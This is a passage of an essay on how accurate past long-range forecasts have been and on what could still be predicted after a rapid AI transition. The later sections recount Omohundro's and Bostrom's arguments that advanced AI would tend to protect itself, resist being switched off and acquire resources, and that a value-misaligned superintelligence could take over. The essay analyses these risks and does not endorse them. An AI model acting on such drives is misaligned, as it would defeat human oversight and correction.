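King, Malthus and Condorcet made too few forecasts for anyone to measure their skill. But since the 1960s, people have published thousands of forecasts about technology and politics. Many of the dates they named have passed, so the results should show whether fast change destroys foresight.

### What a loss of foresight would look like

Being right often isn't enough to show foresight, since anyone can predict that Norway won't invade Sweden next year. Researchers therefore compare a forecaster with a simple baseline, such as the assumption that nothing will change. For yes-or-no questions they often use the Brier score,

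(f − x)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an event 90% scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

If a transition were making the future unforeseeable, forecasters answering similar questions a fixed time ahead, such as five years, would beat the baseline by less and less as change sped up. More of the biggest surprises would also be things nobody had listed, rather than things listed but thought unlikely. Comparing each decade's surprises with lists written before it began would test this.

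A badly chosen baseline can hide a decline in forecast accuracy. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year and forecasters miss by one percentage point. Their error is a third of what it would be under a rule that always predicts no growth. If growth then jumps to 30% and they miss by five points, their error is five times as large but only a sixth of the rule's, so they seem to have improved. A fair test should also report the raw errors and use a baseline that at least continues the latest trend.

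How impressive a success looks also depends on the baseline. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sport and 6% for box-office takings. For sport, adding the two teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points. The market did another 0.4 points better, which was half the gain from adding the records.

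Errors that vary unpredictably in size and direction are better evidence that foresight is failing than errors that are consistent. If everyone expects change to come a third more slowly than it does, next year's forecasters can correct for it.

Nobody seems to have run this whole test, but several studies supply parts of it.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American military strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reported a panel's ratings of these forecasts. Eight experts from industry and universities had independently marked each one from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some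 Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). Albright counted about 45 of the 100 forecasts as accurate, meaning that their average mark was 2 or better.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser points out that this range goes up to 83%, so they must have thought each of the main 100 possibilities was more likely than that, and they should have expected at least 83 successes.

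The panel judged about 80% of their forecasts on computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. The method somewhat favours computing, because every forecast was that something would arrive by 2000, and more things arrive by any given date in a field that moves quickly. Even so, if fast change made forecasting harder, computing should have been among their worst subjects.

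The economist John Kay argued in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone in 1966 who extended the historic rate of progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would, like Kahn's institute, have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics, the field where Kahn and Wiener had most success.

Albright's panel checked whether the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list had happened, but not whether the list had missed any important ones. That would require comparing it with a second list, of the main innovations between 1967 and 2000. Kahn and Wiener would not have done badly on computing, since they included pocket telephones and home computers that communicate with the outside world.

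### Vague wording and flattering examples

Muehlhauser, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, then searched for other graded forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is hard to learn much of value from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to grade. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't define "reliable". Another prediction was for a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If that meant the early internet, the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions.

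Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Graders checking a forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, and most studies had no baseline.

Marking forecasts only as right or wrong also loses information. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and a 1980 forecast put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figures were about 370 parts per million and 6.1 billion. Under a strict standard both forecasts would count as wrong, though both were accurate enough to be useful for planning.

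Selective examples also make it hard to judge how accurate forecasts have been. Muehlhauser observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting cite a few successes, while sceptics cite a few bad failures. A forecaster who is famous for having been right is a particularly poor sample, because the fame depends on the success.

### Three novelists

Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* by choosing people who were famous for something else. He asked the firm Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb ignored their stories and searched 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction. Its graders marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and estimated how far it departed from what people thought at the time.

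The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous ones. The figures for the economy and culture come from subtracting Arb's technology counts from its totals.

| Writer | Technology: correct | Its effects on the economy and culture: correct | Hardest predictions, of all kinds: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
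| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Together | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw people doing business from Bali as easily as from London, but he imagined huge fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea.

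Karnofsky considers the overall record "fine", but admits he has no benchmark to compare it with. A hit rate of half is probably much better than chance here, because most of the specific inventions that anyone might describe never appear. The ratings of difficulty are less trustworthy, because the graders made them decades later and knew what had happened. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones.

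All three writers predicted the economy and culture less accurately than technology. This gap matters more than the overall score because the claim that the future would be unforeseeable is mainly about how people would live.

Karnofsky also reports two gradings of predictions that Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. Of the predictions for 2009, about as many were true or nearly true as were false. Of those for 2019, 52% were flatly false, and failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one. He mostly expected things too soon.

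### Nuclear weapons and borders

The best study of long-range probability forecasts deals with slow change. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people who studied world politics (13 the first time, 34 the second) how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked the 1997 group about 40 possible border changes and secessions. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers once the 25 years were up. The researchers had chosen slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters "a sporting chance".

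On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057, where lower is better. Someone who gave the overall frequency of such events as the forecast for every question would have scored about 0.078, though nobody could have known that frequency beforehand. On borders, the same method would have scored about 0.128. Both groups beat it, but the specialists, at 0.097, did no better than the others, at 0.092.

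A follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), used another measure to see how accuracy changed over longer time horizons. For nuclear forecasts, it measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that became a nuclear power than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. As the horizon lengthened from 5 to 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while the others' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

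Forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons and forecasts about border changes lost accuracy at very different rates over similar periods. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the rates differ because the spread of nuclear weapons has more regular causes. A country needs certain equipment and a strong motive to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

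India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries in the study that became declared nuclear powers. The specialists also gave Iran, on average, a 52% chance of becoming one within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues concede that if Iran had tested a weapon and its neighbours had followed, the specialists' advantage would have quickly disappeared.

The 1988 list of countries also didn't include Ukraine or Kazakhstan, which became independent three years later with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. The forecasters could therefore score well on every question without being asked about one of the period's main nuclear problems.

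### Old dates for thinking machines

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, going back to the 1950s, of when machines would match human intelligence. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is close enough to attract interest but too distant to be checked soon. Forecasters who always put the date about 20 years away aren't responding to evidence, and the earliest predictions had already failed by 2012.

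Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The tendency to predict a date about 20 years away doesn't show that the latest predictions were wrong. One made in 2012 would give a date between 2027 and 2037, so it hasn't failed yet.

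Vinge's forecast that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030 is also still open. He was right about 2005, but that was the easier part to predict. Whether he is right about 2030 may be hard to settle because his wording was vague, and he also counted large computer networks together with their users as a possible form of such intelligence.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median AI expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system had to outperform a professional in the top tenth on most of the work in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the panel does agree by 2100, the median expert put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying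 80% by 25% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, and the chance by 2030 would be lower.

In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, put the first general AI system roughly fifty years away. By the start of 2025, the median had moved to the early 2030s. The event hasn't happened, so these forecasts can't be scored yet, but the change suggests that either the earlier ones were poor or the later ones are. One large piece of news can justify one large revision. But a good forecaster can't predict which way she will next revise her date, so repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that people were reacting too slowly.

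### Recent AI forecasts, scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both beat a sample of educated members of the public.

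Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technologies such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that the tournament was also meant to test whether people who forecast the near term accurately hold particular views about the distant future. The results showed no clear link, so the near-term scores don't show which group to trust about the end of the century.

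The same pattern appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported forecasts from late 2025 of the best score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%.

This apparent five years of progress in a few months was measured on only 15 problems. As a reader of the post pointed out, GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had solved three between them. The experts had expected the best model to solve about two.

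A survey in April and May 2026 gave a similar result on another measure. The research organisation METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, for an AI system to still complete it 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed.

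Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. An update in July, based on more data, raised this to about 75%. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace.

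Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and the result depends on the method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graded predictions covered less than a year, all of it before machines take over AI research in the scenario, which is the part that matters most for unforeseeability.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly expected faster progress than occurred. Todd, whose own forecasts were also too slow, suggests reading their "in six months" as six to eighteen months.

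AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to conflict with Todd's result. Of the five prominent predictions it has settled, one succeeded and four failed, and the failures were all too optimistic. But five predictions chosen for their prominence are a very small and unusual sample. The two results may also be compatible, since the Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd counts it as a modest error.

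### Capabilities and consequences

Nearly all of these scores are for forecasts of what machines can do. Researchers can grade a test result or a competition within days. They have scored far fewer forecasts of how those abilities affect work, politics or family life.

One failure on the Ledger's list shows that a forecaster could be right about what software will do and still be wrong about its effect on jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they did. Software became good at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also do other work and had more scans to read.

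Some forecasts of consequences are on record, but they can't be scored yet. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about the economic effects of AI. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would happen to society if AI research sped up under several stated conditions.

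Some of the questions are better than others because their answers are easier to check. For example, in the survey of late 2025, the institute asked what share of new employees at the 15 largest technology companies would have no more than a year's experience. The median expert expected it to stay close to 7% until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. In 2026, 58% of experts also expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions, but it is much less clear what would prove them wrong.

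The panel's broadest question was how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average forecast among people who answered twice rose between summer 2025 and spring 2026, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These shifts are small on a scale where one point separates electricity from agriculture. The ratings also measure only the size of AI's effect, so a forecaster could correctly predict that AI would be as important as electricity and still have no idea what life would be like.

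### Scoring a change that is still under way

The scored forecasts cover only the years before any rapid transition or, if one has begun, its first few years. The 33 years covered by Kahn and Wiener's forecasts included no change as large as industrialization. Their results can show that people sometimes foresee technology decades ahead, but not that they could do so while growth was speeding up tenfold.

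The AI results come from a period of faster change, and so far they suggest a correctable error more than a general loss of foresight. Most forecasters erred in the same direction, and they had at least considered what happened. The tournament included a question about the mathematics gold medal, for example, and they gave that outcome a low probability. But a tournament can score only the questions its organisers think of, so its results can't include a surprise that nobody listed, just as Tetlock's scores couldn't include Ukraine's missiles.

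The institute's panel has existed only since 2025, so there are still too few years of results to tell whether forecasts made twelve months ahead are getting worse. If they do get worse, researchers will have to check whether harder questions are the reason.

Better forecasters could offset some of the loss. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. The contest's questions had answers within months, so the win doesn't show that AI systems can forecast decades ahead. The result also may not carry over to conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions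 about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

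## What can still be predicted, and what follows for planning

Nobody has been able to check a forecast about the period after a rapid transition against what happened, so predictions about that period have to be based on something the transition would leave unchanged. Writers have suggested the laws of physics, the effects of competition, the means that most goals require, and the values of the people who build the new minds.

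### What no mind can do

Michael Nielsen argued in 1998 that people can rule out some achievements for any future mind, however capable, such as sending signals faster than light. Under special relativity, anyone who could do that could also send messages into the past, which physicists have good reasons to think is impossible. If they are right, a mind spread across Earth and Mars will always wait at least six minutes for a reply from its other half, and nothing anyone does in 2100 will affect a star 50 light years away before 2150.

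People can also discover such limits without new experiments. In 1982 two groups used facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

Nielsen's example from computing was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. The work grows exponentially with the length of the description. If a description of n symbols took 2ⁿ steps, one of 300 symbols would take about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers have proved the problem intractable for ordinary computers that follow fixed steps. Nielsen wrote that they had also proved it for quantum computers, but nobody has, though most experts expect it to be true.

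A limit deduced from physics is only as reliable as the physics. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had almost certainly been shining for less than 500 million years, because no known heat source could last that long. He allowed for sources "now unknown to us", and nuclear fusion turned out to be one. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old.

Nielsen's limits rule out a "completely unknowable" future, but some people who call the future unforeseeable already accept them. Tim Tyler's essay *The Singularity is Nonsense* quotes Bostrom's definition of unpredictability from the 1998 debate, a point beyond which we can "predict nothing, except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics". Nielsen also said he wasn't sure people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, because these are hard to forecast even in the society they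 know.

Chaos also limits prediction. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in predicting a provably chaotic system. A superintelligence therefore couldn't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day a year from now. But it might still control a system it can't predict. Engineers keep unstable fighter aircraft in the air by correcting their course many times a second, without forecasting where a gust would take them.

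In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) used physics to forecast what people or their successors will and won't be able to do. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless research effectively stops, it will eventually provide every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, forecasters can learn about future capabilities by studying machines that nobody can build yet. For example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, and a rocket put Sputnik into orbit in 1957.

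The conjecture could be false if some technologies are too difficult to develop however long people try. It also gives no dates, and Bostrom noted that having a capability doesn't mean using it. No one could have used Tsiolkovsky's equation to predict that the first satellite would be Soviet, or that people would reach the Moon in 1969 and stop going after 1972.

### Competition and common means

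Arithmetic alone is enough to forecast the outcome of competition. Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a type that leaves 10% more descendants in each generation than the others. If nothing else changes, that type will make up more than 99% of the population after 97 generations. This would take humans about 2,400 years, but software that copied itself once a day would take just over three months. Fast change therefore makes this outcome arrive sooner, and someone who knows which traits help a program spread can predict which traits will be common.

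The argument assumes that there are several competitors, that copies resemble their originals, and that nobody is strong enough to stop the contest. Bostrom thought in 1998 that economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of independent, competing agents, but he suspected that there might be only one agent. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that competition could end if one country became a world government, if rivals bound themselves permanently by treaty, or if the first settlers of a star system found it easy to defend. Even where competition continues, the argument predicts only that the winners will be good at spreading, which was equally true of bacteria and the Roman Empire.

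Forecasts about means can also apply to a single mind. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to model their own workings, improve and protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Whether a machine's goal is to prove theorems or make paperclips, it would get further with more computers and achieve little after being switched off. Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence". John Danaher, writing for the IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, concluded that it makes the behaviour of superintelligent machines "slightly more predictable" for humans.

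A small calculation shows why such a tendency might exist without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent can choose between an action that leads to one outcome and another that leaves nine other outcomes open. If the agent's goals rank all ten outcomes at random, its favourite has a 90% chance of being among the nine. An outsider who knows nothing about those goals can therefore predict with the same confidence that it will choose the second action. This supports a preference for keeping options open, but it doesn't show that every agent would want more of everything, since an agent that wanted only to solve one crossword might have no use for extra resources.

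Omohundro described these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so the forecast would be wrong if a designer counteracted them. Nielsen doubted that highly intelligent minds would necessarily want to dominate people, citing the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. He also observed that humans and bacteria both have a claim to rule the Earth because they mostly don't compete for the same things.

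Vinge used similar reasoning about motives in 2007, even though he thought the future beyond a singularity was unimaginable. In a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, he said he didn't expect AIs to exterminate people, because they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup that could function without massive connectivity. When someone asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, he said about four hours.

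### What the builders want

In 1998 Bostrom proposed that history would follow one of a fairly small number of tracks, which he called the track hypothesis. Each track would end in an attractor, the state of the world that realises a particular value as fully as possible. He argued that superintelligent minds would have the technology to make the world match their values. Those values would be their builders' own unless the builders made a serious mistake, and the minds would have no reason to change them later. Forecasting the distant future would therefore require working out what the most influential people will want when someone builds the first superintelligence. The distant future might then be easier to foresee than the near future, just as the destination is easier to predict than the turns in Yudkowsky's example of a drive to the airport.

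Nearly every step is open to doubt. If several groups with different values shared power, they would probably bargain, and the result might not be any group's attractor. The people in charge in 2060 may hold moral ideas that nobody has thought of yet, which is the same problem David Deutsch raised about forecasting nuclear power. The builders of a superintelligence may also fail to give it their values. In 1998, Bostrom treated such a failure as an accident, writing that a superintelligence devoted to making park benches was possible but that it was hard to see why anyone would build one. By 2014, in *Superintelligence*, he regarded a disastrous failure of this kind as the likely default.

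He was more confident that a superintelligence would expand into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Almost any large goal would benefit from more matter and energy, so we can make this forecast without knowing the superintelligence's values. It also holds if only one group wants to expand. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output. That minimum excludes the energy needed to slow down on arrival.

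The night sky provides a partial test of Bostrom's forecast of expansion into space. A wave of settlement moving at half the speed of light would cross our galaxy in about 200,000 years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, yet astronomers have seen no sign of such a wave. Vinge suggested that older civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with, but Bostrom disagreed. Bostrom can explain the lack of evidence by supposing that civilisations are extremely rare, but then there are no other cases to support his forecast. People could also agree to prevent expansion. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary ban on sending settlers beyond the solar system, though it would have to hold for everyone able to launch a probe.

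### A detailed forecast: *The Age of Em*

Hanson put several of these arguments together in *The Age of Em* (2016), probably the most detailed forecast of life after a rapid transition. The forecast is conditional on people learning to scan a human brain and run a working copy of it on a computer before they can build equally capable machines in any other way. Hanson called such a copy an em, short for emulation. Armstrong and Sotala use a 1994 version of the idea as their example of a conditional forecast.

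Hanson derived most of the rest from ordinary economics. Once one em exists, anyone who can pay for a computer to run it on can make a copy. If an em earns more than its hardware costs, someone will make more copies until competition pushes wages down to about that cost. Employers will copy the most productive people, so he expected most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand humans. Factories can make computers much faster than parents can raise children, so the economy might double every month or so. Humans who had investments would mostly live on them.

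We can predict other details from physics. Hanson's typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person. If people notice a delay of a tenth of a second in conversation, such an em would notice a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light can travel 15 kilometres and back. Two ems would therefore have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk comfortably, which is one reason to expect them to crowd into dense cities. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but this would feel like a thousand years or more to its inhabitants.

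Critics mostly doubted that ems would stay so human. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in 2016, thought that people would soon alter ems' minds in ways that made Hanson's evidence about human workers irrelevant. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, expected owners to copy the most docile people they could find, which would make ems closer to slaves than to workers competing for wages.

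The condition also looks less likely than it did in 2016. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Meanwhile, developers have made AI far more capable without copying a brain. Some of Hanson's forecasts could still hold if AI isn't copied from brains. The argument about wages depends only on owners being able to copy workers cheaply, whatever those workers are made of, but his chapters on how ems would befriend, marry and manage one another depend on the ems being human.

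Adding detail also makes a forecast less likely to be entirely true. If a forecast contains 20 independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 12%. A reader can learn more from a detailed forecast by judging each inference separately than by asking whether the whole scenario will happen.

### Whether planning makes sense

Bostrom objected in 1998 that if the strong unforeseeability claim were true, people would have no reason to steer the transition, because nobody could say whether a careful transition was more likely to turn out well than a reckless one.

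This objection shows what someone who accepts the claim must give up, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, since the world may not allow people to plan as they would like. Vinge accepted part of this loss when he gave up on long-term plans for a singularity and devoted his 2007 talk to futures without one, in which plans for more than fifty years ahead could be very useful. This strategy is reasonable if the plans would do no predictable harm should a singularity happen.

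Weaker versions of the claim leave much more room for planning. If a transition were only a structural break, old models would fail, but many effects of present actions would last. For example, a seed bank buried in rock would still hold seeds. If the outcome space were incomplete, people could still work on the dangers they had listed. Even someone who had no idea what survivors would do could try to reduce the chance that everyone dies during the transition. They would only need to judge that survival is more likely to turn out well than badly. If they refused to make that judgment, Bostrom's objection would apply in full.

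Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, examined a similar difficulty for all long-term effects in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost anything a person does changes the distant future. If you help a stranger across the road, you may slightly delay a driver, who then conceives a different child. That child's descendants will affect millions of people. You can't foresee these effects, and they may matter far more than the help you gave.

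Greaves argued that you can ignore an action's unforeseeable effects when you have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. For every story in which helping someone leads to the birth of a tyrant, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The actual effects of the two choices will differ, but the differences cancel out in expectation. If an action has a known benefit of 1 unit and an equal chance of doing 1,000 units of good or harm later, its expected value is still 1 unit.

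She thought that other cases were harder because people have real reasons to expect effects in both directions. Giving out mosquito nets saves children from malaria. This may increase the population, or parents may respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children, and a larger population might be good or bad for those who live later. These considerations need not cancel out. Suppose the donor can only say that the chance of the large effect being good is between 45% and 55%. The expected later effect could then be anywhere from −100 to +100, a range far larger than the known benefit of 1.

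Most proposals for steering a rapid transition are of this harder kind. Funding one AI laboratory to be careful could make the whole industry safer, or it could start a race. A planner can't dismiss these effects the way they might dismiss an action's chance effects on which people are conceived.

Planners may also be unaware of some effects because nobody has described them. In a 2017 theory by Karni and Vierø, whose rule for new possibilities appeared earlier, a person assigns a probability and a value to discovering something she can't currently imagine. Someone who expects such discoveries to be bad will give something up to avoid them, while an optimist will seek them out. The theory makes her choices consistent but doesn't determine whether she should be optimistic. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays in 2025 that people who care equally about everyone affected often can't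 say whether an action is better or worse overall, because they are unaware of so much of what matters.

Still, planners can sometimes reasonably account for outcomes they haven't listed. Suppose negotiators are choosing between a permanent treaty and one that members can amend. They think the permanent treaty would be worth 10 in any future they have considered and nothing in any other, while the amendable one would be worth 8 and 5. The permanent treaty has the higher expected value if the chance of a future they haven't considered is below about 29%, and the amendable one does if the chance is higher. At 20%, for example, the permanent treaty is ahead by 8 to 7.4, and at 40% the amendable one is ahead by 6.8 to 6. The negotiators don't have to describe the unlisted futures to make this comparison, but they have to believe that being able to amend the treaty would help in them.

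### Scenarios and symptoms

Vinge's method was to write scenarios, which he said in 1998 can show people which symptoms to watch for and which strategies are safest. In one scenario, nobody ever builds a machine as intelligent as a person, because the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount of usefulness, and large software projects would keep failing.

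Such failures would be a poor indicator, he noted, because some would happen even on the way to a singularity. He preferred to watch how people build large systems. If they went on engineering software in a fully predictable way, he would bet on failure. If within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems were best described in biological terms, a singularity was probably coming. He also suggested watching for lasting technological unemployment and for research groups that no longer ran short of scientists and engineers.

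The value of a symptom depends on how much more likely it is in one scenario than in another. Suppose a forecaster thinks a singularity is as likely as not, and that biological methods would appear in 80% of cases on the way to a singularity but in only 20% of cases otherwise. Seeing them should raise her odds to four to one in favor of a singularity. If failed projects would occur in 60% of cases on the way to a singularity and 90% of cases otherwise, seeing them should move her from even odds to only three to two against.

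Vinge's main symptom has held up rather well. In 2012 a neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers now train their most capable systems on examples instead of writing out their rules. His 2007 list of symptoms of failure included falling demand for advanced hardware, but demand has risen.

That talk also shows how scenarios can lead to practical advice. Vinge called the world without a singularity the "Age of Failed Dreams" and gave it three possible sequels:

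- In "A Return to MADness", countries revive the threat of mutual nuclear destruction, and one bad afternoon ends civilisation.
- In "The Golden Age", population falls gently and everyone enjoys a high standard of living.
- In "The Wheel of Time", which he thought the most plausible, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

He recommended research into longer, healthier lives and self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, with much cheaper space launches as the first step. He wanted many separate settlements partly so that they could learn from one another's disasters. Doctors learn which habits are dangerous by following thousands of people, but humanity has only one civilisation to observe.

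Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations between Washington and Moscow would then be broken off. Another group estimated the probability of the break alone and gave a lower figure. The combination can't be more likely than the break alone, but it was easier to imagine. A planner who reads three vivid scenarios may also forget that other futures are possible. Mitchell Porter, another of the commenters in 1998, proposed listing every question on which scenarios differ and making a grid of all the possible answers, so that empty cells would show which futures had been neglected. With ten yes-or-no questions, the grid has 1,024 cells, which is too many to consider individually, and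 it still omits any possibility that the questions don't cover.

### Plans that do tolerably well

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed using computers to find policies that do tolerably well across thousands of simulated futures, without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They measured a policy's regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available policy for that future. Analysts then look for futures in which a promising policy fails and revise the policy.

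A made-up example shows how this works. A government is deciding how much to spend on preparing for mass unemployment, and its analysts score three plans out of ten:

| Plan | No transition | Slow transition | Fast transition | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing extra | 10 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Spend heavily now | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Spend a little, and more if unemployment rises | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

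The third plan is best in only one future, where it ties, but its largest regret is by far the smallest of any plan's. The government needs to recognise rising unemployment when it happens and act on it, but it doesn't need to know in advance which future is coming.

Although the method is meant for deep uncertainty, its result depends on which futures the analysts think to include. Suppose they add a transition so sudden that the government has no time to expand its programme, in which the three plans score 0, 10 and 1. The third plan's largest regret rises to 9, and spending heavily becomes the best choice. The method can also be wasteful if most of the simulated futures are very unlikely.

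The policy analysts Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued that preparation doesn't require accurate prediction. They recommended learning from experience, paying close attention to the present and building resilient institutions. Bostrom replied that each of these relies on prediction. Experience helps only if its lessons will still apply, and nobody can build a resilient institution without some idea of what might threaten it. He thought flexible plans were often wise, but that people might avoid some traps only by foreseeing them.

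### Keeping options open and slowing down

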